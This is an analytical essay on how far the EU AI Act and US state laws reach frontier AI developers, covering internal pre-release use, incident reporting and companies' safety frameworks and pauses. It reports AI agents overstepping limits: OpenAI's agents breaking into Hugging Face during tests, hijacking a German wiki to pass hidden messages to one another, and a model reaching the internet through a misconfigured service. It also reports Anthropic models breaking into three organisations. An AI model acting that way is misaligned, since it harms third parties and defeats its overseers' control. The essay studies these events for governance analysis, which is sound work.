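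In 2024 Meta withheld from the European Union its models that could interpret images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, allowed people living in the Union and companies based there to use its text-only models but not its image-reading ones. The underlying dispute was about privacy law and Meta's wish to train its models on Europeans' public posts.

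Apple and Meta kept selling the full versions of their products elsewhere and made Europeans wait or go without, rather than redesigning the products worldwide to satisfy European regulators. Both cases are good evidence that companies will split their products when a European rule affects features or data. They are not good evidence about the AI Act's duties on models, which began to apply only in August 2025.

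Europeans do not always get less when a company offers them a separate version of its service. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, a 2026 opinion article in the Brussels Times that is optimistic about the Act, acknowledges that some American companies responded to earlier EU laws by changing only their European services. Such changes protect Europeans if they are good, but they give the Union no influence over what the companies do elsewhere.

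Privacy law has some counterexamples. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a 2019 study finding that 58% of popular websites let American visitors both delete their personal data and take a copy elsewhere, two rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Offering everyone a delete button costs a website little. It is not surprising that Meta resisted giving up a valuable source of training data, which costs far more.

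No large American developer is known to have trained a separate flagship model for Europe. This may be because it is hard to make separate versions of a model for different markets, or because the EU AI Act has not yet required anything that would make a European version worthwhile.

### Similar documents, uncertain cause

The best case for a Brussels effect on frontier developers is that their safety documents have come to resemble what European rules require. CSIS compared nine policy frameworks up to June 2026: six American state bills, the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the promises companies made at a summit in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal for future legislation. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a summary of it, assess their models' risks and take measures to reduce them.

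CSIS doubts that the Union exported this approach. It describes the resemblance as "coevolution", in which governments and companies developed similar ideas together between late 2023 and 2025. The same companies and some of the same experts advised lawmakers on both sides of the Atlantic. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported California's vetoed SB 1047 and then chaired the group that drafted the Code's measures on technical risk mitigation. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Governor Newsom commissioned after the veto. CSIS also argues that the first influential document in the field was President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set a compute threshold that most state bills adopted and that EU negotiators used as a benchmark.

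The dates support CSIS. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, before EU lawmakers had agreed any rules for general-purpose models. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies Plus* (2025) reports that 16 companies promised in Seoul in May 2024 to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and to publish frameworks by February 2025. The Code was still in draft when that deadline passed. Its second draft contained a commitment to write a safety framework and give it to the AI Office. This looks more like Europe adopting company practice than companies adopting European rules.

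American law could also explain what developers publish now. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that California's law and the Code both call for a framework. If an American developer posts a detailed one on its website in 2026, California's law is at least as likely a reason as the Code. In December 2025, shortly before that law took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it.

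Some companies based outside the European Union cite its AI Act in their own documents. A Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies worldwide, reported by The Brussels Times, found that nearly half of those citing the Act had their headquarters outside the Union, more of them in the United States than in any other country. But a company with European customers has good reason to mention the Act even if it follows the rules only for those customers. The sample also covers companies that use AI, very few of which train frontier models.

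A better test would be to look for changes that the Code asks for and American law does not, made soon after the Code appeared. Google DeepMind made at least one such change in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the final Code, when it added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities covered by its safety framework. The Code treats manipulation as a systemic risk, while the state laws leave it out. The timing suggests that the Code may have prompted the change, but Google's researchers had studied manipulation for years and might have added it anyway. OpenAI had done the opposite that April, when it dropped persuasion from the risks its framework tracks, and it still signed the Code a few months later.

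*Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks, along with each company's own account of what it changed. It examines how many changes companies leave unmentioned and whether their commitments grow stronger or weaker over time. Researchers could use the same collection to look systematically for European influence by comparing revisions before and after July 2025. They could also roughly compare the Code's signatories with Meta, which refused to sign. If the signatories added the Code's distinctive requirements to their worldwide frameworks and Meta did not, the case for a Brussels effect would be much stronger, though still not conclusive with so few companies.

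European rules might also keep developers from cutting back on testing. A developer that wants to test less because a competitor does may keep its worldwide tests, since it needs the results for the AI Office anyway. This could be the Code's most useful effect outside Europe, but outsiders would have trouble detecting it because the company's behavior would not change.

### Laws modelled on the Act

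Siegmann and Anderljung describe four ways foreign governments can come to adopt European ideas. A government may copy a law because it seems well made, or agree to similar rules in international negotiations. Companies that already follow the European rules may lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors face the same costs. The Union can also apply pressure through trade.

South Korea has gone furthest of the three countries most often compared with the Union. Its AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024 and in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI in areas such as health care and hiring, a category much like the European "high-risk" one. It also requires large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But the compute threshold for its safety duties is 10²⁶ operations, the American figure rather than the European one.

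Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that sorts AI systems by risk and bans some uses, as the AI Act does, and sent it to the lower house. Brazil had already drawn on the GDPR for its data protection law. Canada introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022, with duties on "high-impact" systems, but the bill died in January 2025 when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session. Both countries began work on their laws before the Union had finished its own, so some of the resemblance may come from governments facing the same problems at the same time.

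Crum's alternative to the Brussels effect, which he calls experimentalist governance, fits this record fairly well. In this account, countries facing an uncertain problem try different rules, watch one another and borrow what seems to work. No one directs the process, and the Union learns from other countries as well as influencing them. South Korea's mixture of a European category and an American threshold is what this theory would predict. Crum adds that the declaration from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 reflected many of the AI Act's concerns without citing it, and that the United States and Britain refused to sign the declaration.

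Copying the Act into American federal law would be harder still. Gmeiner argues that several of its duties would conflict with the First Amendment, which restricts government interference with speech far more tightly than European law does. American courts could strike down such duties if Congress imposed them, but they cannot easily stop a company from choosing to follow the European version, because the First Amendment limits only the government. On her account, market pressure can therefore lead companies to adopt rules that Congress might be unable to impose. The First Amendment objection is probably weaker for safety frameworks and incident reports than for rules about what a chatbot may say. Three states already require such frameworks and reports, though no court has tested those laws on First Amendment grounds.

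Almada and Radu expect the Act to have some Brussels effect, particularly for general-purpose models with systemic risk, but they worry about its spread because it treats AI as a matter of product safety. Product safety law measures a risk by multiplying its probability by its severity. That works for a machine that might injure someone, but less well for discrimination, or for many small intrusions that together do serious harm. Countries that copied the Act might think they had protected fundamental rights when they had not. Almada and Radu add that the Union was pushing for a separate human rights treaty on AI, negotiated at the Council of Europe, to follow the Act's approach, which could make this gap in protection harder to fill.

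As Almada and Radu acknowledge, most other governments can avoid this by adding rights laws that the Union's limited powers kept out of the Act. The objection is also weaker for the risks that frontier developers test for, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. These are the kind of severe, identifiable harms that product safety law was designed to prevent, even if nobody can estimate their probability with much confidence.

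## Do any of these laws reach a model before it is released?

A regulator that controls access to a market has the least power over a model that the developer isn't selling. After training a new model, a developer may use it internally for weeks or months to write software, run experiments or look for security holes. During that time, someone could steal the model, or the model could attack other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A company could also keep its best model to itself permanently, leaving a regulator no sales to threaten.

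The AI Act and the American state laws cover some of what happens before release, mostly by requiring developers to assess and report risks. But in December 2026 neither the European Commission nor any American authority had a clear power to forbid a developer from testing its own model.

### Placing a model on the market

The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models depend on "placing on the market", which means first making a model available in the Union. Article 3 defines making available as supplying a model for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. Selling access over the internet clearly qualifies, but a developer that only lets its own engineers use a model does not seem to be supplying it to anyone.

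Article 2(8) also exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research.

Recital 97 makes the answer less clear. Recitals are numbered explanations at the start of an EU law, and courts use them to interpret the articles but not to override them. Under Recital 97, the duties on models apply once a model is on the market, including as part of a product the developer sells. A model used for "purely internal processes" is exempt only if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The recital also states that models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations".

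Lawyers can therefore argue either that the Act does not cover purely internal use, or that it covers internal use of the most capable models. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters argues that internal tests fall outside the Act. He cites the exemption in Article 2(8) and argues that the duty to report serious incidents applies only to models already on the market. He considers this gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. In aviation, by contrast, he notes that independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

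The case for covering internal use relies on the end of Recital 97. If engineers use an unreleased model to write the code for a paid chatbot, the model is arguably essential to that product. Even if it isn't, the recital's sentence about systemic risk makes no exception for internal use. The Act itself also requires developers to notify the Commission of a large model, which can be due before training ends, and to assess risks from the model's development. These duties suggest that lawmakers meant to cover at least some activity before release.

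For tests, the exemption is the stronger argument, because it is in an article and a recital cannot override it. It is weaker for a model that staff have used every day for half a year, since writing a company's commercial software is hard to describe as research or testing. The developer may also have to explain how it assessed the risks during development if it later releases the model in Europe, but not if it keeps the model private.

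This gives companies a reason to keep some models away from Europe. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) uses "avoision" for conduct that obeys the letter of a law but defeats its purpose, and includes distancing a model from the EU market. It compares abuse of the AI Act's research exemption to Japan's use of a similar exemption in whaling rules to kill about 330 whales a year. The paper found little evidence of avoision under the Act, which was still new. But a developer could keep a large model at home and sell Europeans a smaller one trained on its output.

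### Duties that start during training

The Code of Practice covers a model's whole life, including training. A company that signs the safety and security chapter must complete its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model. During training, it must run lighter tests at points it has set in advance, such as after a certain amount of compute, and protect the weights from theft. It must complete the full risk assessment before release.

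These steps are more specific than anything in the Act. But if the Act does not cover a model that stays inside the company, the Commission has no obvious way to enforce the Code for that model.

California's SB 53 is clearer about internal use. It applies to a company that has trained a frontier model or started to train one, so some of its duties apply before release. The company must explain in its safety framework how it manages catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. A large developer must review its safeguards before releasing a model and before using it extensively inside the company. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

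California therefore receives regular information about internal use, unlike the Commission. But the state does not approve the assessments, and SB 53 gives no official the power to block a model's use.

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow California's approach to internal use, but the duties they impose had not taken effect when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. From 2028, the Illinois audits should also cover the commitments a developer makes about unreleased models in its framework.

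### Federal power before release

Federal officials see some models before release under voluntary arrangements, but these do not let them forbid a test. President Biden's 2023 order went further by requiring developers to report planned training runs above its compute threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

Export law comes closest to regulating internal use. The Commerce Department could in principle bar a company's foreign staff from using an unreleased model, as it did with Anthropic's released models in June, but American staff could continue testing. The department would also have to know about the model, probably from the developer.

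Federal officials who are involved in a model's release do not necessarily oversee how the company tests it. Officials had a say in the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the public version had safeguards against misuse. The version OpenAI used in its July tests had no such safeguards, according to Punto Informatico's *Hugging Face*.

### The Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's agents began to attack Hugging Face on 9 July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model that OpenAI had not released. IAPP's *Notes from the AI Governance Center* reports that Hugging Face alerted "the authorities" before it knew whose models were responsible, but does not specify which authorities.

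The Commission confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had notified it of the incident. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, described this as good cooperation but gave no details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead member on AI, was much less satisfied. He complained that an agent had broken into another company's systems "and we learned of it from a corporate blog" (The Next Web, *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*). He cited the episode in urging the AI Office to use its powers more actively (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

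Commission officials gave a different account on 31 July, the day after Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations. They said OpenAI and Anthropic had both told them about the incidents privately before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both accounts can be true, because Benifei sits in the Parliament and OpenAI notified the Commission. His complaint is still a fair criticism of a system in which elected lawmakers and the public depend on what a company decides to publish.

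#### Whether OpenAI had to tell the Commission

Article 55 requires providers to report serious incidents involving models with systemic risk to the AI Office "without undue delay". A report must describe the chain of events, the model's part in them, the cause and the company's response, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Code, which OpenAI signed, sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches.

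Whether Article 55 applied depends partly on which model was responsible. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI had to report this incident but that future ones may not be reportable. That is plausible because the attack involved more than one model. OpenAI already had duties for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a public version by the time the company disclosed the attack. But OpenAI said the unreleased model was chiefly responsible, and a break-in by that model alone would be harder to fit under Article 55.

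A Commission official quoted anonymously in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) said that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees, calling it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent that escapes during development as having been put into service.

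Scannell has the better argument on the text. The Act's definition depends on supplying a model to others, and OpenAI did not supply anything to Hugging Face by losing control of its agents. Article 2(8) excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption, but that phrase describes planned trials outside a laboratory, and this was not a planned trial. The Commission would also have to show an effect on the EU market. Bot Mutiny reports that the attack affected customers in the Union, while Hardwareluxx reports that Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets or packages.

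The Commission's approach makes sense as policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But the Commission would have a stronger legal case if it concentrated on GPT-5.6 Sol, or if lawmakers amended the exemption.

Whatever the Act covered, the Commission could not compel OpenAI to do anything in July because, according to Lawfare, the AI Office could only engage with developers informally until its powers began in August. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot fine it for what it did in July, before the penalties applied, but that argument would not excuse a false answer to the formal questions the office has sent since.

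#### Incidents that companies do not notice or report

The Commission heard about the Hugging Face attack fairly quickly because OpenAI came forward, but that may not always happen. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI later filed an incident report, but the Commission would not say when, so outsiders cannot judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

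OpenAI did not formally report another security incident, known as RubyGems. A Commission spokesperson confirmed this in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* and said that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with the company. Euractiv adds that the Act does not make clear how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it. In October, the Commission's Scientific Panel warned that many incidents may go unreported.

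A stricter deadline would not have helped with the wiki incident while OpenAI did not know what its agents were doing. Regulators would need a way to find such incidents themselves or to require better monitoring before tests begin.

#### American law after the attack

SB 53 was in force in July, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the attack as a loss of control, because nobody is known to have been hurt. The law has a separate category for models that deceive their developer, and it is debatable whether that applied. If OpenAI did file a report, the public might not know, because California keeps these reports confidential and its first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

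If OpenAI tests a model carelessly, California's best option may be to sue the company for breaking the promises about internal use in its safety framework, although such a suit would depend on how specific those promises were.

Older laws also apply to a break-in. A legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that the attack violated California's computer crime law. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit. On 14 October, the FTC reportedly used its general consumer protection powers to demand documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither action depends on whether OpenAI had placed a model on the market, but both began months after the attack.

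### Who could have stopped the test

| Authority | Before the July test | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | No power to stop it | From August, could demand documents and evaluate released models; coverage of the unreleased model disputed |
| US Commerce Department | Could have tried to bar foreign staff from the models, but not the test itself | Could restrict exports of the models |
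| FTC | No power to approve or forbid tests | Could demand documents and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
| California | Could require risk assessments, but not stop the test | Could sue over a broken safety framework or a false statement |
| New York and Illinois | Frontier laws not yet in force | No powers under those laws |

The Commission would be in a somewhat better position if OpenAI ran a similar test today, because the safeguards it can now seek for a risky released model might include safer testing. The Commission still has no general power to approve tests in advance, and a test using only unreleased models would raise the same dispute over Article 2(8).

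Congress could close much of this gap by passing the FRONTIER Act, whose emergency power would cover internal use. Officials would still have to recognise the danger before the test. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, within days of OpenAI's disclosure. According to Punto Informatico, it would cover companies with at least $500 million in yearly AI revenue and models developed with at least $100 million of computing power, with fines of up to $20 million a day. But its shutdown power would apply only after an incident, so it would not have stopped the July 2026 test, which only OpenAI could have called off at the time.

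## Do developers' own commitments bind them?

OpenAI could have called off its July test because a developer, unlike an outside regulator, sees a model's test results first, employs the people who understand them and decides whether training continues. A developer can also act fast. OpenAI has since built a "control room" that can stop its research models from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The European Commission's response to the attack has taken months. Developers would be the best regulators of frontier AI if knowledge and speed were enough.

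Developers often lack a reason to keep a promise that has become expensive. Anthropic's and OpenAI's published commitments affected their conduct in 2025 and 2026, but each company can rewrite its own rules, and Anthropic dropped its most demanding promise before it had to act on it. The costly pauses of 2026 mostly came after serious accidents, while governments were threatening to step in.

### From threshold to safeguard

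In a safety framework, a company promises to have certain safeguards in place before it goes further with a model that has a certain dangerous capability. One such capability in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is significantly helping people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. For models that could do this, Anthropic promises a set of protections it calls ASL-3, including classifiers that block dangerous requests, rewards for outsiders who find ways past them, and security against theft of the model's weights.

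Anthropic first applied these protections in May 2025. Explaining its latest rewrite of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says the earlier version led it to develop better classifiers. This is the company's own account, but it is plausible because classifiers annoy customers, and the company might have done less work on them without the policy.

*Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defines two levels of capability. A model with "High" capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability could open up entirely new routes, so it also needs safeguards during development. The framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.

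Developers' commitments are weakest at the tests used to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold and needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, but passing does not show that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but more powerful models were available by the time it ended. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out. This is cautious, but the company decides case by case whether to do it.

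It is even harder to say when AI has automated AI research. Anthropic will consider this threshold crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. In July 2026 it clarified that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI tools. Anthropic reasons that steady progress may well stay steady. That may be right, but the company both sets the threshold and decides whether its models have crossed it.

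### Who can say no

At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer approves relevant training and release decisions. This officer and the chief executive propose changes to the company's scaling policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest. The trust cannot veto changes, but since April 2026 it has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it must approve the reviewers. Another outside reviewer checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures, but not whether its decisions were safe.

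At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations, and the company's leadership makes the final decisions. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company, can review those decisions through its board's Safety and Security Committee.

A board can in principle dismiss a chief executive who ignores the company's safety framework. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within a week. Although the dispute was not about a safety framework, it showed that a board's formal power gives it little control if employees and investors side with the chief executive.

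California's law makes some of these promises enforceable, but OpenAI and Anthropic each keep a separate document for legal compliance. OpenAI wrote its Frontier Governance Framework to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and says its Preparedness Framework may go beyond legal requirements. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework alongside its scaling policy. Each company can therefore loosen its more ambitious policy without changing the one it wrote to comply with the law.

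### Anthropic gives up its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of the policy removed that promise and turned some demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves, into recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic will follow those recommendations only under certain conditions.

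Anthropic argues that the danger depends on every developer. If it stopped while others continued, it says, the least careful companies would set the pace and Anthropic could no longer do safety research at the frontier. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

The company still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until its lead disappears. If it has strong evidence that all its relevant competitors can make that argument, it will delay until it matches their precautions. In the most likely situation, a close race against at least one careless competitor, it doesn't promise to delay but says it would strongly consider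 doing so.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) points to a footnote that already allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, which drew criticism at the time, according to Fortune (2025). The clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and announce the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

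Williams and Freund disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but warmed to it. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that an honest account of what a company will do is better than a promise it will break. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it would trigger very expensive duties. Their main worry is that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added transparency.

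The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is harsher in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions, and that readers should treat the new policy as a plan because the company can change it at any time. He is right about the second point, since Anthropic issued four more versions in the next five months, though one strengthened the trust's role.

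Anthropic has carried out some of the plan. It promised a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and in August it published a *Risk Report* (2026) that also discusses unreleased models. Its public roadmap set a goal of finding ways past its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) lists this goal as completed on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic chose the goal and judged for itself whether it had succeeded, but the goal was specific enough that failure would have been embarrassing.

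### The pauses of 2026

The best evidence that developers can restrain themselves comes from OpenAI, whose agents caused the most trouble. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. This stage of training rewards a model for successful behaviour. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI said stricter security had caused "significant costs and delays" to its research. New monitoring alone added an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covered.

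The two reasons OpenAI gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* were the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, at which the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development. The second reason suggests that the framework influenced the company.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did not give the company much guidance on Critical capabilities. In 2025, a critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet worked out how to respond to them. In August 2026, when it may have had a model with such capabilities, OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

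On 20 September a model in training used a misconfigured network service to get limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. On 28 September it announced it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. Astra had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but OpenAI was not satisfied that it would avoid unauthorised actions. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026).

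Anthropic made a smaller sacrifice when it paused its riskier training environments for several weeks and halted outside cybersecurity evaluations after finding that its models had broken into three organisations. It announced this on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

| Decision | Cost to the company | Reason inside the company | Outside threat at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
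| Anthropic drops its pause promise, February | None; it gained freedom to continue | Future safeguards looked too costly to adopt alone | Little federal pressure for safety |
| OpenAI pauses some training, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest run | Hugging Face attack; possible Critical model | Shutdown bill in Congress; new EU power to fine |
| Anthropic pauses risky training environments, August | Several weeks of that work | Its own models' break-ins | Same bill and EU powers |
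| OpenAI pauses its top models, September | 11 days | A model reached the internet | EU demands for information |
| OpenAI holds back GPT-6.1 Astra, September | A planned release | Unauthorised behaviour | White House meeting the next day |

No authority is known to have ordered any of the pauses, but each happened while some authority was threatening to act. OpenAI also had selfish reasons to stop, since an agent that escapes can damage its owner's systems and reputation. With so many motives, nobody can say how much the commitments contributed. Political pressure does seem to have mattered, since Anthropic loosened its rules in February, when the government was pressing for faster development, while both companies held back when lawmakers and regulators were angry.

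OpenAI's two pauses were also short, lasting 25 days in total, and neither stopped all its work. By Amar Ujala's count of major releases, the four largest American developers each released a model about every four weeks in 2026, so the pauses took up roughly one such interval. OpenAI still launched a new flagship model in November. It says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new safety reviews slow its releases, which would be a more lasting constraint than the pauses if the company keeps them.

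### How companies kept earlier promises

In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven AI companies to promise safety measures, and nine more joined over the following year. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) split eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models before release. They then searched each company's publications up to the end of 2024 for evidence that it had met them.

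The 16 companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body. The average score for protecting model weights from theft was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A company that scored zero published no adequate evidence, but it may still have acted. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about security in particular. The scores also cannot show whether a company acted because of its promise. OpenAI, for example, might have tested its models without one. Wang and colleagues blame the design of the promises, because the wording was often vague and the White House set up no way to monitor what companies did.

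The Seoul promises of 2024 were more specific, because each company had to publish a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of these frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave them between 8% and 35%. Most lacked a numerical limit on acceptable risk, or a clear capability level at which the company would stop development. The comparison is severe, since those industries have had decades to develop their methods. It also covers only what companies promise, not whether they do it.

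The Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for much stricter AI rules, grades companies on both their policies and their conduct. Its AI Safety Index of December 2025 covered eight developers and gave none a grade above C+. A panel of experts assigns the grades, so the index depends more on judgement than the other two studies do. All three predate the pauses of 2026.

### A race with a small lead

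Anthropic's explanation for its new policy closely follows a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman published in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). In the model, several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution wins.

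Two competing teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader's advantage is *d*. Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and its competitor's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the leader chooses precaution *s*. The other team can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. Or it can cut its own precautions to just below *s* − *d* and win, which is worth about *s* − *d*. It cuts them if

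*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*, that is, if *s* > *d*/*e*

To stay ahead, the leader can therefore take precautions only up to *d*/*e*, its lead divided by the level of enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. With the same lead and full enmity, the limit falls to 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. If the lead is zero, the leader takes no precautions. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show why Anthropic promises to delay when it is clearly ahead and not when the race is close.

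In the full model, more teams, more enmity between them, or more information about competitors can each increase the danger. Teams that know exactly how close their competitors are have more reason to cut corners on safety than teams that have to guess.

The model assumes one race with one winner, while real developers sell successive AI models for years and can lose customers after an accident. That helps explain why OpenAI accepted short pauses that the model would not predict in a close race. The model also leaves out binding agreements between teams and any government that could impose a minimum level of precaution on all of them. A minimum would help the careful team most, because it could no longer lose by being careful. This is presumably why Anthropic asks for regulation while declining to bind itself alone. Williams and Freund think that, by Anthropic's own logic, the company should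 push harder for such rules.

### Promises under the threat of law

Governments can change the result without passing a law if companies believe one is coming. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in Europe's plastics and paper industries and found that the threat of legislation gave companies an important reason to regulate themselves. A company that would rather write its own rules than receive stricter ones has a reason to make the voluntary rules work and to press its competitors to follow them, though much of that reason disappears once the threat fades.

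Events in the autumn of 2026 tested both ideas. Staff at AI companies called for slower development in a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, an industry agreement on pace, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* that Altman agreed with the essay and promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too.

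Companies promised to accept embedded evaluators, who don't slow a developer down much in a race. An agreement on pace would, and competitors who agree to limit their output may also break antitrust law. By early December, neither company seemed to have published a report from an embedded evaluator, and there was no industry agreement on pace. The number of new flagship models released in November also suggests that development hadn't slowed. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

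Outside evaluators could still matter later if they can publish what they find about companies' precautions. In the race model, knowing a competitor's capabilities makes things worse, but a company that could verify a competitor's precautions would have less reason to cut its own. Two of Anthropic's conditional promises depend on such evidence.

#### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, and to set up an internal team that checks whether the monitoring works. Each also promises to hire an outside auditor and to make an independent board committee responsible for ensuring that any problems found are fixed.

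Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no common testing method or auditor. The companies choose their own auditors, who report to the board committee. The accord improves on the 2023 promises by adding an outside check, but gives the public no obvious way to see the results. Wang and colleagues had recommended that companies publish such evidence within about six months of making a promise.

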